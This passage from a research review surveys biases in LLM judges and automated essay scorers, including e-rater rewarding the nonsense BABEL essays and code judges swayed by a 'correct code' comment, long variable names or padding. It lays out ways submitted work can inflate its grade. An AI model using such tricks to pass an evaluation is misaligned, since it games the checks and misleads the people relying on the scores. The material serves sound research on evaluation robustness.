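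The judges comparing pairs had no reference answer. Without one, it can make sense to trust a hedged answer less, because people and models are sometimes right to doubt themselves. The judges marking single answers had the reference, so they had little reason to consider the hedge. In comparisons, hedging can change which model looks better. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5's 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time once GPT-4o's answers were hedged.

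*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports a similar result from simulated job interviews. A Llama model credited 7 of 11 confident candidates with at least basic competence, but only 2 of 11 candidates who gave the same technical content in hedged language. The sample was small, and the model was again an older one.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran older bias tests on current judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The tests covered padding, emotional tone and citations, but not hedging. Some of the known biases have nearly disappeared. For the 2026 language models, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the prompt did, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas the 2026 models penalize them.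 *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found less bias from padding in stronger judges, though some remained.

Emotional tone is still a problem. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with pairs in which both answers were correct but one was clearer. When the clearer answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model (the kind of judge that JEV is) chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. Tone also biased the 2026 language models. Since both answers were correct, this is an effect of presentation, not a failure to recognize the right answer. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the change was justified.

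Invented citations now tend to count against an answer. A typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time, but only 41% when that answer had an invented citation. Some of the citations were implausible, so penalizing them may have been sensible, and real citations would make a fairer test.

The decision models reacted much more strongly to bad reasoning than to tone. When a rewrite broke the reasoning in the better answer, the probability they assigned to that answer fell by about 0.83. So a judge can be very sensitive to tone and still notice a serious flaw in the argument.

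### Agreement between judges

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges often agree because they all respond to formatting, fluency and confident tone. If they are right, the same score from several companies' judges does not by itself show that the score is accurate.

In one study, 32 language models each completed 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, ranging from fiction to financial reports. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every text at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts by the same model had an average correlation of only 0.72.

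Averaging alone could explain that difference. Suppose each judge's score for a single text has an independent random error of two points. The judge's average over 100 texts then has an error of only 0.2 points, which would hardly affect the ranking, because the models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8. Even so, judges that agree on which model is best may disagree about a particular answer. Neither figure shows whether the judges are right, because the study had no human ratings to compare their scores with.

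Song and colleagues then required each judge, before scoring, to write down relevant expert knowledge, list biases that might affect it, and create its own rubric with five criteria specific to the task. For a Gothic horror story, criteria such as "Atmospheric Dread Construction" and "Psychological Ambiguity" replaced "Suspense" and "Style". Agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on texts by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that the original agreement came largely from surface features, and that expert knowledge disrupted that agreement.

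A simpler explanation is that the judges were grading different things. Two good examiners will agree less if one grades a story for dread and the other for psychological ambiguity, even if neither cares about polish. The study's variations mostly support this. In a separate breakdown, judges with independent rubrics had correlations of 0.22 and 0.25 on the two models' texts. When they all used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria under them, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70.

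Song and colleagues reply that such generic headings push the judges back to surface features. That objection is weaker for another variation, in which Claude wrote a knowledge-based rubric for each task and the other two judges used it. Their agreement was 0.61 and 0.65, close to the original 0.64 and 0.67. If shared attention to polish had produced most of the original agreement, a shared rubric of expert knowledge should have lowered it too. The comparison suggests that much of the drop came from using different rubrics, though it isn't decisive because it involves only one pair of judges.

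Song and colleagues also point out that expert knowledge increased agreement in education (by 0.22) and academic writing (by 0.27) but slightly reduced it in literature (by 0.06). They take this as evidence that the overall drop isn't just noise. But rubrics would also differ less in fields with established professional standards. Also, none of the drops reported for individual fields is close to the overall drop of 0.14 to 0.22. Pooling the fields could produce a bigger drop if the judges disagreed about which fields had the better texts, but the paper doesn't show that they did.

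The paper's main example is a pitch deck for a Chinese education startup. In the paper's opening account, the company offers for-profit school tutoring, which China's "Double Reduction" policy banned in 2021. Gemini gave the deck 9.9 and Claude 9.3, with Claude praising its formatting and professional tone. With the new method, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, while Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

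The judges' full comments in the appendix don't match that account. Claude and GPT both describe the company as a provider of vocational education. They criticize the deck for not explaining how it complies with the policy, which is a much smaller fault than proposing an illegal business. They also point out that the revenue-per-user figures contradict the totals. The original scores probably underweighted that problem, since the judges had given the deck's financial credibility an average of 7.3. But we can't tell whether polish was the reason without a plainly written version of the same deck to compare.

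Other examples in the paper show judges catching errors in polished work. With the new method, all three judges detected that the overseas figures in a professional-looking financial report were invented, and scored the report between 4.5 and 4.7. The original judges had already given it only 5 for data accuracy. Only the four-cell design described earlier could show whether the method makes judges less dependent on polish.

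### The reasons judges give

A judge's explanation might reveal whether style affected its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with labels instead of prose style. They gave six older judges pairs of labeled answers, for example one marked as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels and counted how often the judges' written reasons mentioned them.

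On factual questions, swapping the dates on the answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, in favor of whichever answer was labelled as new. None of its explanations mentioned the date. On creative writing, the change for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and none of its explanations mentioned the date either. Averaged over all the labels and judges, the change was about 18 points for factual answers, with 10% of explanations mentioning the label, and about 23 points for creative ones, with 2% mentioning it.

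The mention rate includes explanations for verdicts that the label didn't affect, so even a judge that always disclosed the label's influence wouldn't reach 100%. But this hardly explains zero mentions alongside a 71-point change. Conversely, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, although swapping that label made almost no difference to its choices.

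*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) comes closer to testing style, because it made the wording of one answer more assertive. With ordinary prompts, this shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points in the direction of this cue. The judges' explanations also changed, even when the verdict stayed the same. A judge may therefore describe an assertive answer as better reasoned without mentioning its tone.

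A judge can report the evidence correctly in its explanation and still reach the wrong verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database had to decide whether an AI agent had copied it correctly. The judge's prompt included a false warning from a supposed expert. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there but still failed the agent.

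## Grading essays and written exams

### How e-rater predicts a human score

Ellis Page, who began automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities teachers care about, such as apt word choice, from countable features that tend to accompany them, such as the share of words not on a list of common words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, calls these features proxies and argues that automated essay scorers still work in much the same way.

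E-rater's proxies for vocabulary are the rarity of the words and their average length. For development and organisation, according to Perelman, it counts the paragraphs and measures how long they are. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list twelve features in the 2016 version, including sentence variety and a measure of coherence that relies partly on transition words. The model that combines them into a score is a linear regression:

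*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₂*x*₁₂.

Each *x* is a feature and each *b* is a weight that ETS fits to human scores. If word rarity has a positive weight, rarer words always raise the score, even in an essay that makes almost no sense.

The predictions can still match human scores closely. Students who write well under time pressure also tend to write more, know more words and make fewer mistakes, so an engine can get most scores about right without assessing what an essay means. Perelman compares this to inferring from a wall of books that a house's owner is well read, which is usually right but can be wrong if a decorator bought the books for display.

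Developers usually report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 − *D*/*C*. *D* is the average squared difference between the human and machine scores, and *C* is what that average would be if the two sets of scores were unrelated. If *D* is 0.5 and *C* is 2, kappa is 0.75. Kappa would still be about 0.74 if one essay in a thousand were nonsense that deserved a 1 and got a 5. So a high kappa on ordinary essays is very weak evidence of how the engine would treat an essay that has the proxies for quality without the quality itself.

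### The BABEL essays

In 2014, Perelman, a retired director of writing programs at MIT, tested this with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman. After four weekly meetings, they had built the BABEL Generator, which turns one to three keywords into about 500 words of gibberish. One of its essays includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." To make longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs.

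Perelman submitted the essays to Score It Now, a paid website where e-rater scored practice essays for the GRE, the American graduate school exam. The passage about pendulums comes from an essay that got 6 out of 6. In all, 38 essays received scores, half of them arguing a position and half analysing someone else's argument. The average was 5.3. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, gives the score and length of each one, which add up as follows:

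| Length in words | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 949 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950 to 999 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

All the essays came from the same generator and were equally meaningless, so length probably explains much of the difference between a 4 and a 6. Another essay got no score because its 1,071 words put it over the limit.

The fluency of these essays is debatable. Cahill and colleagues describe the sentences as syntactically well formed, but Perelman points to glaring article and preposition errors that e-rater did not flag, and few readers would find the essays smooth. E-rater seems to have raised scores for the countable features that usually accompany fluent writing, which is a cruder error than overrating good prose.

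Rewarding an essay that makes no statements is a fault even by the exam's own standards. ETS told GRE candidates that scoring emphasised "critical thinking and analytical writing skills" rather than "grammar and mechanics", and such an essay has no argument to assess. An engine that grades writing quality may still reasonably ignore a false statement.

### The ETS detector and Perelman's answer

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 exam questions, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to distinguish BABEL essays from student essays with similar e-rater scores. On essays held back from training, it correctly classified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 student essays.

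The detector used e-rater's own features. On every task, the vocabulary measure for BABEL essays barely overlapped with that for student essays, because no student uses so many rare words. The same measure had helped the BABEL essays get high scores. A linear regression can only treat rarer words as better, whereas a decision tree can learn that too many are a bad sign.

Cahill and colleagues also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to see whether it would flag honest students. Their breakdown by task shows 90 flagged essays, or about 1 in 4,800 (their abstract says 76, which is the figure for one task). Human raters had given 58 of these essays a zero or marked them unscorable, given 31 a score of 1, and given one a score of 2. As far as anyone knows, none was a BABEL essay, so they are false alarms in a sense, but no good essay was among them. E-rater sends flagged essays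 to a person, so a false alarm does little harm.

Perelman replied that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, because students can't run BABEL in an exam hall. The program was only meant to expose how e-rater scores essays. The detector doesn't change that scoring, and students could memorise long words and pad their paragraphs without triggering it. The 2016 version of e-rater did score many BABEL essays lower than the 2014 version, often giving them a 3 on the GRE-style tasks. But it still gave a 5 to almost all the BABEL essays on a task that asks students to compare two sources, where nonsense should be especially easy to penalise.

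Cahill and colleagues concede much of this. They say that essays with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of words in an essay. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive student essays, but on the fifth, which had two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably.

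Perelman's objection is right about the scoring, but BABEL can't show how much a real student could gain from such tricks. In an earlier ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman points out that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Scores from real candidates are better evidence. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher on average than human raters did, and suggested that memorised passages might be one reason. E-rater also gave African American candidates lower scores than human raters did.

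On the GRE itself, unlike on the practice website, a trained person also read every essay. If that person's score and e-rater's differed by too much, a second person's score replaced e-rater's. This would stop pure nonsense from getting a 6, but an essay that e-rater overrated slightly would keep part of the gain, because the final score was the average of e-rater's score and the person's.

### Neural essay scorers

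Neural scorers learn their own features from the text of scored essays instead of using a fixed list. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested four neural scorers and a feature-based one called EASE. They worsened each of 2,600 answers by American high school students in several ways, such as adding false statements, song lyrics or unrelated Wikipedia sentences, deleting the ending, or shuffling the sentences. The edits affected up to a quarter of the answer.

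EASE scored about 80% of the edited answers higher than the originals. The neural scorers varied widely. One correctly lowered about 90% of the scores, while another, Memory-Nets, raised about half and lowered the other half. Whether the added material was relevant made little difference to the scores, even though four of the eight questions tested reading comprehension, where relevance to the passage was part of what the exam was meant to measure.

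EASE and Memory-Nets raised about half the scores when false sentences were added to the answers. Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 people, who cut scores by an average of 24% when the added statements were false and 29% when they were true but irrelevant. In both cases they often cited relevance as the reason, so they seem to have objected more to the statements being off topic than to their being false. This suggests that the test mostly measured something other than the ability to tell truth from lies. The survey also covered only the kinds of edit that the automated scorers had handled badly, so it exaggerates the overall gap between people and machines.

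Kabra and colleagues also tested scorers on nonsensical BABEL essays. A scorer built on BERT, a language model from 2018, gave them 87% to 97% of the available marks above the minimum on all eight questions. Its designers had trained it to resist off-topic essays and shuffled paragraphs, but this evidently didn't help with nonsense. SkipFlow, a neural scorer designed to measure how ideas connect across an essay, gave the BABEL essays only 20% to 40% of those marks. Kabra and colleagues then retrained scorers on edited answers with reduced scores, which improved the results only marginally.

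### What raises an LLM's score

The edits in those tests often changed several things at once. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) designed each edit to change only one of three qualities common to the rubrics of major English tests: correct language, complexity of language, and organisation. GPT-4 Turbo corrected errors and rewrote essays in more complex or simpler language, while a program misspelled words, swapped words within sentences and shuffled sentences. In one of the more complex versions, a student's hope to "open my own personal store" became a plan to inaugurate a boutique, later described as an "emporium".

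The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 1,100 essays from the TOEFL, ETS's test of English as a foreign language. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 9,900 scored essays. The other two models received only a prompt.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors | +1.03 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell words | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
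| Swap words within sentences | −1.26 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| More complex language | +0.42 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Simpler language | −0.69 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle all sentences | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| *Agreement with people (kappa)* | *0.74* | *0.38* | *0.39* |

BERT agreed with human raters far better than the other models, yet its scores hardly changed when an essay's sentences were put in random order. This is probably because students don't write essays that way, so the training data wouldn't have taught it to penalize the disorder. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama took some points off for it, but far fewer than GPT-4 Turbo took off for misspellings. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a few hundred scored essays. It then agreed with human raters nearly as well as BERT did, and it generally kept the broader sensitivity of an LLM.

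Most of the score changes in the table are what the rubrics call for. The TOEFL measures command of English, so correcting a student's English ought to raise the score, and the rubrics also reward a broad vocabulary. But no people scored the edited essays, so we can't tell how large each change should have been, or whether replacing "store" with "emporium" deserves more than a point. Wang and colleagues also made no edits to content, because they reasoned that these would inevitably change the language too. The experiment therefore can't compare the effect of fluency with the effect of correctness.

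GPT-4 Turbo's written feedback was less sensitive to edits than its scores were. Annotators who saw only the feedback on an essay and on its edited version could always detect edits that made the language more complex, but they detected shuffling of the whole essay only 20% of the time. A student whose argument was out of order might therefore lose marks without learning why.

Other researchers have studied how heavily LLM scorers weight different features of a text, but a correlation between a feature and a score doesn't show what the model is doing internally. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) intervened inside 25 small language models as they graded English essays by Taiwanese students. The exam's official rubric has separate criteria, such as grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and relevance. If the models applied these criteria separately, the researchers should be able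 to change one without affecting the others.

To test this, the researchers took 26 good essays and had an LLM write versions that were worse on a single criterion, such as grammar. Two trained raters confirmed which criterion was damaged in each version. For each criterion, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on the good essays and on the damaged ones. They then added that difference to the model's activity while it graded a damaged essay. Adding the grammar difference should help an essay with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary difference does.

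For five of the six criteria, adding the criterion's signal raised scores, typically by 0.2 to 0.4 points. But a signal that matched the criterion being scored raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one. The models seem to have used something like a single measure of quality for all the criteria. The signal for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect, and the signal for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect. A model like this might output separate marks for grammar and relevance that don't reflect separate judgments.

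This finding may not apply to the judges people use in practice. The largest model had about 10 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. Most agreed only modestly with human scores, although the seven that agreed best showed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues also note that human raters let their overall impression of an essay affect their marks on each criterion, so the models could have learned to do the same from people. They describe how the Duolingo English Test limits the problem by letting an LLM's rating of one aspect of the writing affect only the part of the overall score reserved for that aspect.

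### A Polish legal exam

In exams for professionals, graders can often give only a few marks for writing. Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a legal judgment on an invented case. The committee awards up to 90 points for substance, including 30 for using the right legal provisions, and up to 10 for language. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the 2025 exam. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o's prompt included the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

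| Author | Substance: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language: committee | Language: GPT-4o | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably, with a pass mark of 50. The biggest gap was on legal provisions, where the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every one 28. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist and that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem that wasn't in the case. On language, GPT-4o and the committee were only a point apart for the Claude and GPT-4.1 judgments.

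Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overvalued style and length. The committee's experience makes that plausible, because its members initially thought the texts looked like valid judgments and changed their minds only on closer reading. One member said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

But the scores for Bielik, a small Polish model, don't fit this explanation well. The committee described its judgment as so terse that it was incomprehensible, with no professional legal language, and gave it 3 out of 10 for writing. GPT-4o still gave it 77 of the 90 points for substance, nearly as many as it gave the two polished judgments. A judge swayed mainly by polish or length should have scored them further apart. GPT-4o seems not to have checked the law in any of the three. However, it also gave Bielik a high mark for language, so it may have found the text more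 polished than the committee did. Nobody wrote a polished and a plain version of the same flawed judgment, which would have settled the question.

The committee also knew that AI models had written the texts, which might have made it harsher, though its members denied this. Such harshness could hardly explain a gap of 51 to 77 points. A more serious limitation is that the comparison involves only three texts and one judge, a model from 2024.

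### Thai bar exam essays

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, ran a similar comparison with 26 mostly recent LLM judges. Five candidates, one of them secretly Claude 4.6 Opus, each answered three questions in a mock Thai bar exam. Three qualified examiners and all the LLMs scored each of the 15 answers out of 10. All the graders had the same question, official answer and grading regulation, which awards marks for both the conclusion and the reasoning.

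There was no such inflation in Poland. The examiners' scores averaged 4.7, 6.3 and 6.3. The three LLMs that the researchers studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, averaged 5.9, 6.1 and 6.2. On two of the three questions, these LLMs agreed with each other about as well as the examiners did.

The examiners disagreed mainly over three answers to the remaining question. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decided the case. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two considered it good and gave between 6 and 8. The regulation has no rule for deciding which grading is right. Of the 26 LLMs, 22 gave average scores at or near those of the lenient examiners, and none consistently scored as low as the strict one.

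Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro each named the missing provision in their comments on all three answers, so this isn't a case of an LLM missing an error because the essay reads well. They treated the omission as less serious than the strict examiner did, as had two of the three human experts. The disagreement comes from a gap in the rubric, and an exam board that shares the strict view would need to add it to the rubric before using an LLM to mark.

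The Thai judges may have done so much better than GPT-4o did in Poland for several reasons. Most of them were newer models, and the Thai regulation made them choose a category for the answer before giving a score. The answers were also better. The examiners gave only one of the 15 an average below 4, and the three LLMs were more generous to that one, averaging 4.5 against the examiners' 2.3. So the Thai results are reassuring about ordinary exam answers, but they barely test whether LLM judges give high marks to very bad ones, as GPT-4o did in Poland.

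## Judging code and mathematical proofs

Two qualified examiners can disagree about what grade a legal essay deserves, as they did over the Thai bar exam. Such disagreement is less likely with programs and proofs. Running a program on test inputs shows whether it gives the right outputs, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones. A tester can also change a program's presentation without affecting whether it works, either by editing the comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, or by renaming a variable throughout.

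Tests are an imperfect standard because they only cover the cases that someone thought to include. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 504 AI-written patches passed the tests that reproduced the original bug, but an LLM judge rejected 219 of them, for example because they didn't fix the underlying cause. Some of those rejections were mistakes. In five of them, the judge cited compilation errors, but code that doesn't compile can't pass a test.

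### Comments and names that don't affect the program

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether LLM judges are influenced by changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. They used programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests on the site AtCoder, in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language they took one correct and one wrong solution to each of 200 problems, 2,000 programs in all. The wrong solutions ran normally but gave wrong answers, so a judge had to find a mistake in the logic. Six LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 read each problem and program, reasoned about them, and judged whether the program was correct, without tests or a reference solution.

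Moon and colleagues removed the original comments, then made one change at a time. Some versions had the comment "correct code", a comment attributing the program to an expert or to a beginner, or a few comments that misdescribed what the program does. In other versions, every variable name was 24 random letters, or the program began with an unused function. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that three of the judges accepted.

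| Change | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct | Gemini 2.0 Flash: wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 37 | 80 | 37 | 64 | 19 |
| "Correct code" | 92 | 49 | 88 | 48 | 83 | 35 |
| Expert author | 85 | 39 | 81 | 40 | 63 | 19 |
| Random long names | 87 | 45 | 84 | 48 | 73 | 31 |
| Unused function | 78 | 33 | 82 | 43 | 61 | 20 |
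| Beginner author | 80 | 29 | 76 | 32 | 53 | 13 |
| Misleading comments | 61 | 18 | 69 | 24 | 49 | 15 |

The comment "correct code" made every judge accept more programs in every language, including more wrong ones. The effect was largest for the two Llama models. The comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate from 49% to 83% for correct Python programs and from 17% to 42% for wrong ones. CodeLlama-34B, an older model specialised in code, accepted 98% of the wrong programs that carried the comment.

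Surprisingly, comments that attributed the program to an expert had little effect, even though they also included assurances such as "guarantees a correct solution". Attributing the program to a beginner lowered acceptance in 95% of comparisons, usually by a few points.

Misleading comments lowered acceptance the most, changing accuracy by an average of 15 points. The judge only had to decide whether each program did its task, and the correct programs still did, though a human reviewer might also reasonably object to comments that could confuse the next programmer. In one example, the judge repeated a comment's false description in its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting a correct program.

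### A more lenient judge, not a less capable one

In the signal-detection terms described earlier, the "correct code" comment shifted GPT-4o toward accepting programs, whether they were correct or wrong. Without the comment, it accepted 84.7% of correct Python programs and 36.9% of wrong ones. With the comment, it accepted 92.2% of correct programs and 49.0% of wrong ones.

| | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
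|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | 1.02 | −0.33 | 1.36 | −0.35 |
| "Correct code" | 1.42 | −0.03 | 1.44 | −0.70 |

The comment moved GPT-4o's threshold but barely changed its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. The small rise in *d*′ is too small to distinguish from noise, since *d*′ has a standard error of about 0.14 with 200 programs of each kind. Misleading comments moved the threshold the other way, to 0.33, and *d*′ fell only to about 1.20.

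Overall accuracy hides most of this. GPT-4o's accuracy on Python fell only from 73.9% to 71.6% with the comment. Llama 3.1 70B had been rejecting half of the correct programs, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 71%. A tester who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the comment was harmless or even useful.

If every program carried the comment, the judge could still rank programmers or models correctly. The ranking can be wrong when only some programs carry it. Suppose model A solves 60% of a set of problems and model B solves 50%, but B puts "correct code" at the top of every program. At the rates above, GPT-4o would accept 66% of A's programs and 71% of B's, so B would rank higher. B would stay slightly ahead even if it solved only 39% of the problems.

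The threshold shifts also complicate Moon and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are no more robust. Misleading comments reduced Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python programs by 24.5 points and that of the much smaller 8B model by only 10. But the 8B model had accepted just 12% without those comments, so its rate could fall by at most 12 points. Its threshold moved by about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the larger model. The GPT-4o models fit the conclusion better, since GPT-4o's threshold moved slightly more on Python than GPT-4o-mini's.

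### Why unreadable names helped

Some of these effects are not due to fluency. The comment "Correct code" makes a claim about the program but hardly makes it easier to read. The random names made programs harder to read, yet they raised acceptance in 80% of comparisons, which is the opposite of what a preference for readable code would do.

Moon and colleagues tested this further with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python, using random names of 1 to 48 letters. Single letters made the judge slightly stricter. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. They suggest that the judge may take long names as a sign of sophistication. Contest programs often use names like `a` and `b`, so a long name, even a random one, may also make a program look more like professional software.

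Adding enough unused code had a similar effect. One unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages. Adding eight lengthened the average correct program from about 330 characters to 1,940, and Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for wrong ones. Again, *d*′ stayed at about 1.2 while the threshold fell.

The judges' explanations suggest that these changes can mislead them in different ways. In one example, a comment declared a wrong program correct, and the judge gave the wrong verdict even though its reasoning was sound. In another example, with renamed variables, the reasoning itself was wrong.

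Having Gemini write test cases first didn't solve the problem. The tests were never run, so Gemini had to work out what the program would do on each one. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance by 8 points for correct programs and 7 for wrong ones, and average accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 72% to 67%.

All the judges in this experiment are old, and such comments may affect current models much less. As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra almost never missed a visible bug when comparing two programs, and a judge that can find the bug has little need for the comment as a clue. Reviewing a change to a large software project is much harder, because the bug may be apparent only from code elsewhere in the project.

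### Reviewing changes to real software

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which contains the altered code and a description, and other programmers comment on it before accepting it. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can tell when a review comment is wrong in *CRJudgeBench*. They started with 764 real comments that human experts confirmed as technically correct and 65 confirmed as incorrect, all from ten popular Python projects. To get more incorrect comments, they edited correct ones by reversing a statement, naming the wrong piece of code, or attaching the comment to the wrong place. For example, "These imports are not used" became "These imports are used". Experts checked that each edited comment was false.

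The judges could search the project's files before deciding. On the 359 test comments, Claude Opus 5 accepted 99% of the correct comments but 88% of the false ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 97% and 91%, respectively. The best general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, missed 79% of the false comments. The scoring was generous, since it counted a false comment as caught if the judge noticed and corrected the error along the way, even if its final verdict was wrong.

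In signal-detection terms, Claude Opus 5 had a *d*′ of about 1.0 and a *c* of about −1.7, which is an extremely lenient threshold. Both figures are rough because it rejected only three correct comments. Some leniency makes sense. About 92% of the real comments were correct before Pan and colleagues added the edited ones, so a judge that accepts human reviewers' comments by default will usually be right. But the same default would lead to more errors with AI reviewers. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which developers rejected 56% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, a widely used tool.

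Training helped somewhat. Pan and colleagues taught a smaller model, Sentinel, to gather evidence from the project more carefully. In one training example, the comment was "Unused import". The student model searched the old version of the code, failed to find the import, and was about to call the comment false. A teacher model then directed it to the proposed change, where the import first appeared. Sentinel caught 38% of the false comments while accepting 99% of the correct ones. Some of that gain may come from training on the same kinds of edit.

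The false comments were about as fluent as the correct ones, so fluency may not be why the judges missed them. Judges also miss many problems when they review the code itself. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight models 350 real pull requests and found that they identified only 15% to 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. Extra information about the surrounding code and tests made all eight models worse. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that LLM reviewers look far better on synthetic examples than on real pull requests. On real ones, the F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of reports that are right, was 0.066 out of 1. In that comparison, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet 4.6. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which followed reviews over several rounds of revision, also found low detection rates.

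LLM reviewers can also be too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks and asked five models whether each solution met the stated requirements. The models often rejected correct code. They made more mistakes when the prompt also required an explanation and a fix, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that something is wrong. So a judge that accepts nearly everything in one setting may reject too much in another.

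### Descriptions, labels and commit messages

Code reviewers often see information such as who wrote the code, what it is supposed to do and what earlier checks found. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied this kind of information while LLMs looked for security flaws in the same code. It affected the verdicts of every model they tested. The effect was greater for flaws that require understanding what the code does than for those that match a familiar pattern. This resembles the result for JEV in question answering, where misleading style did the most damage on problems the judge couldn't work out.

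The models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw. If the code really is vulnerable, this would raise a simple accuracy score. *Beyond True or False* (2026) likewise found that correct verdicts on security flaws often rest on faulty reasoning. Tests of code reviewers therefore need the scoring rule from the test with out-of-date clauses, which counted a catch only if the judge named the right problem.

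Labels can also bias a judge that is comparing two answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), two Qwen models compared answers to software engineering tasks. When the prompt described one side as authoritative or refined, the judges tended to choose that side whether or not it was right, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. The "correct code" comment similarly raised acceptance of both correct and wrong programs. A prompt that rewarded longer answers had a similar effect but favored the other side. However, these cues were in the judges' instructions, which a judge has more reason to follow than a boast inside the work it is judging.

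Good comments are legitimate evidence when they explain what code is meant to do. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments helped models repair bugs. But when the comments had been generated from the buggy code, the models performed the same as they did without useful comments, or slightly worse. Such a comment can describe the bug as intended behaviour. The experiment tested code repair rather than judging, but a reviewer who relies on comments for the programmer's intention could be misled in the same way.

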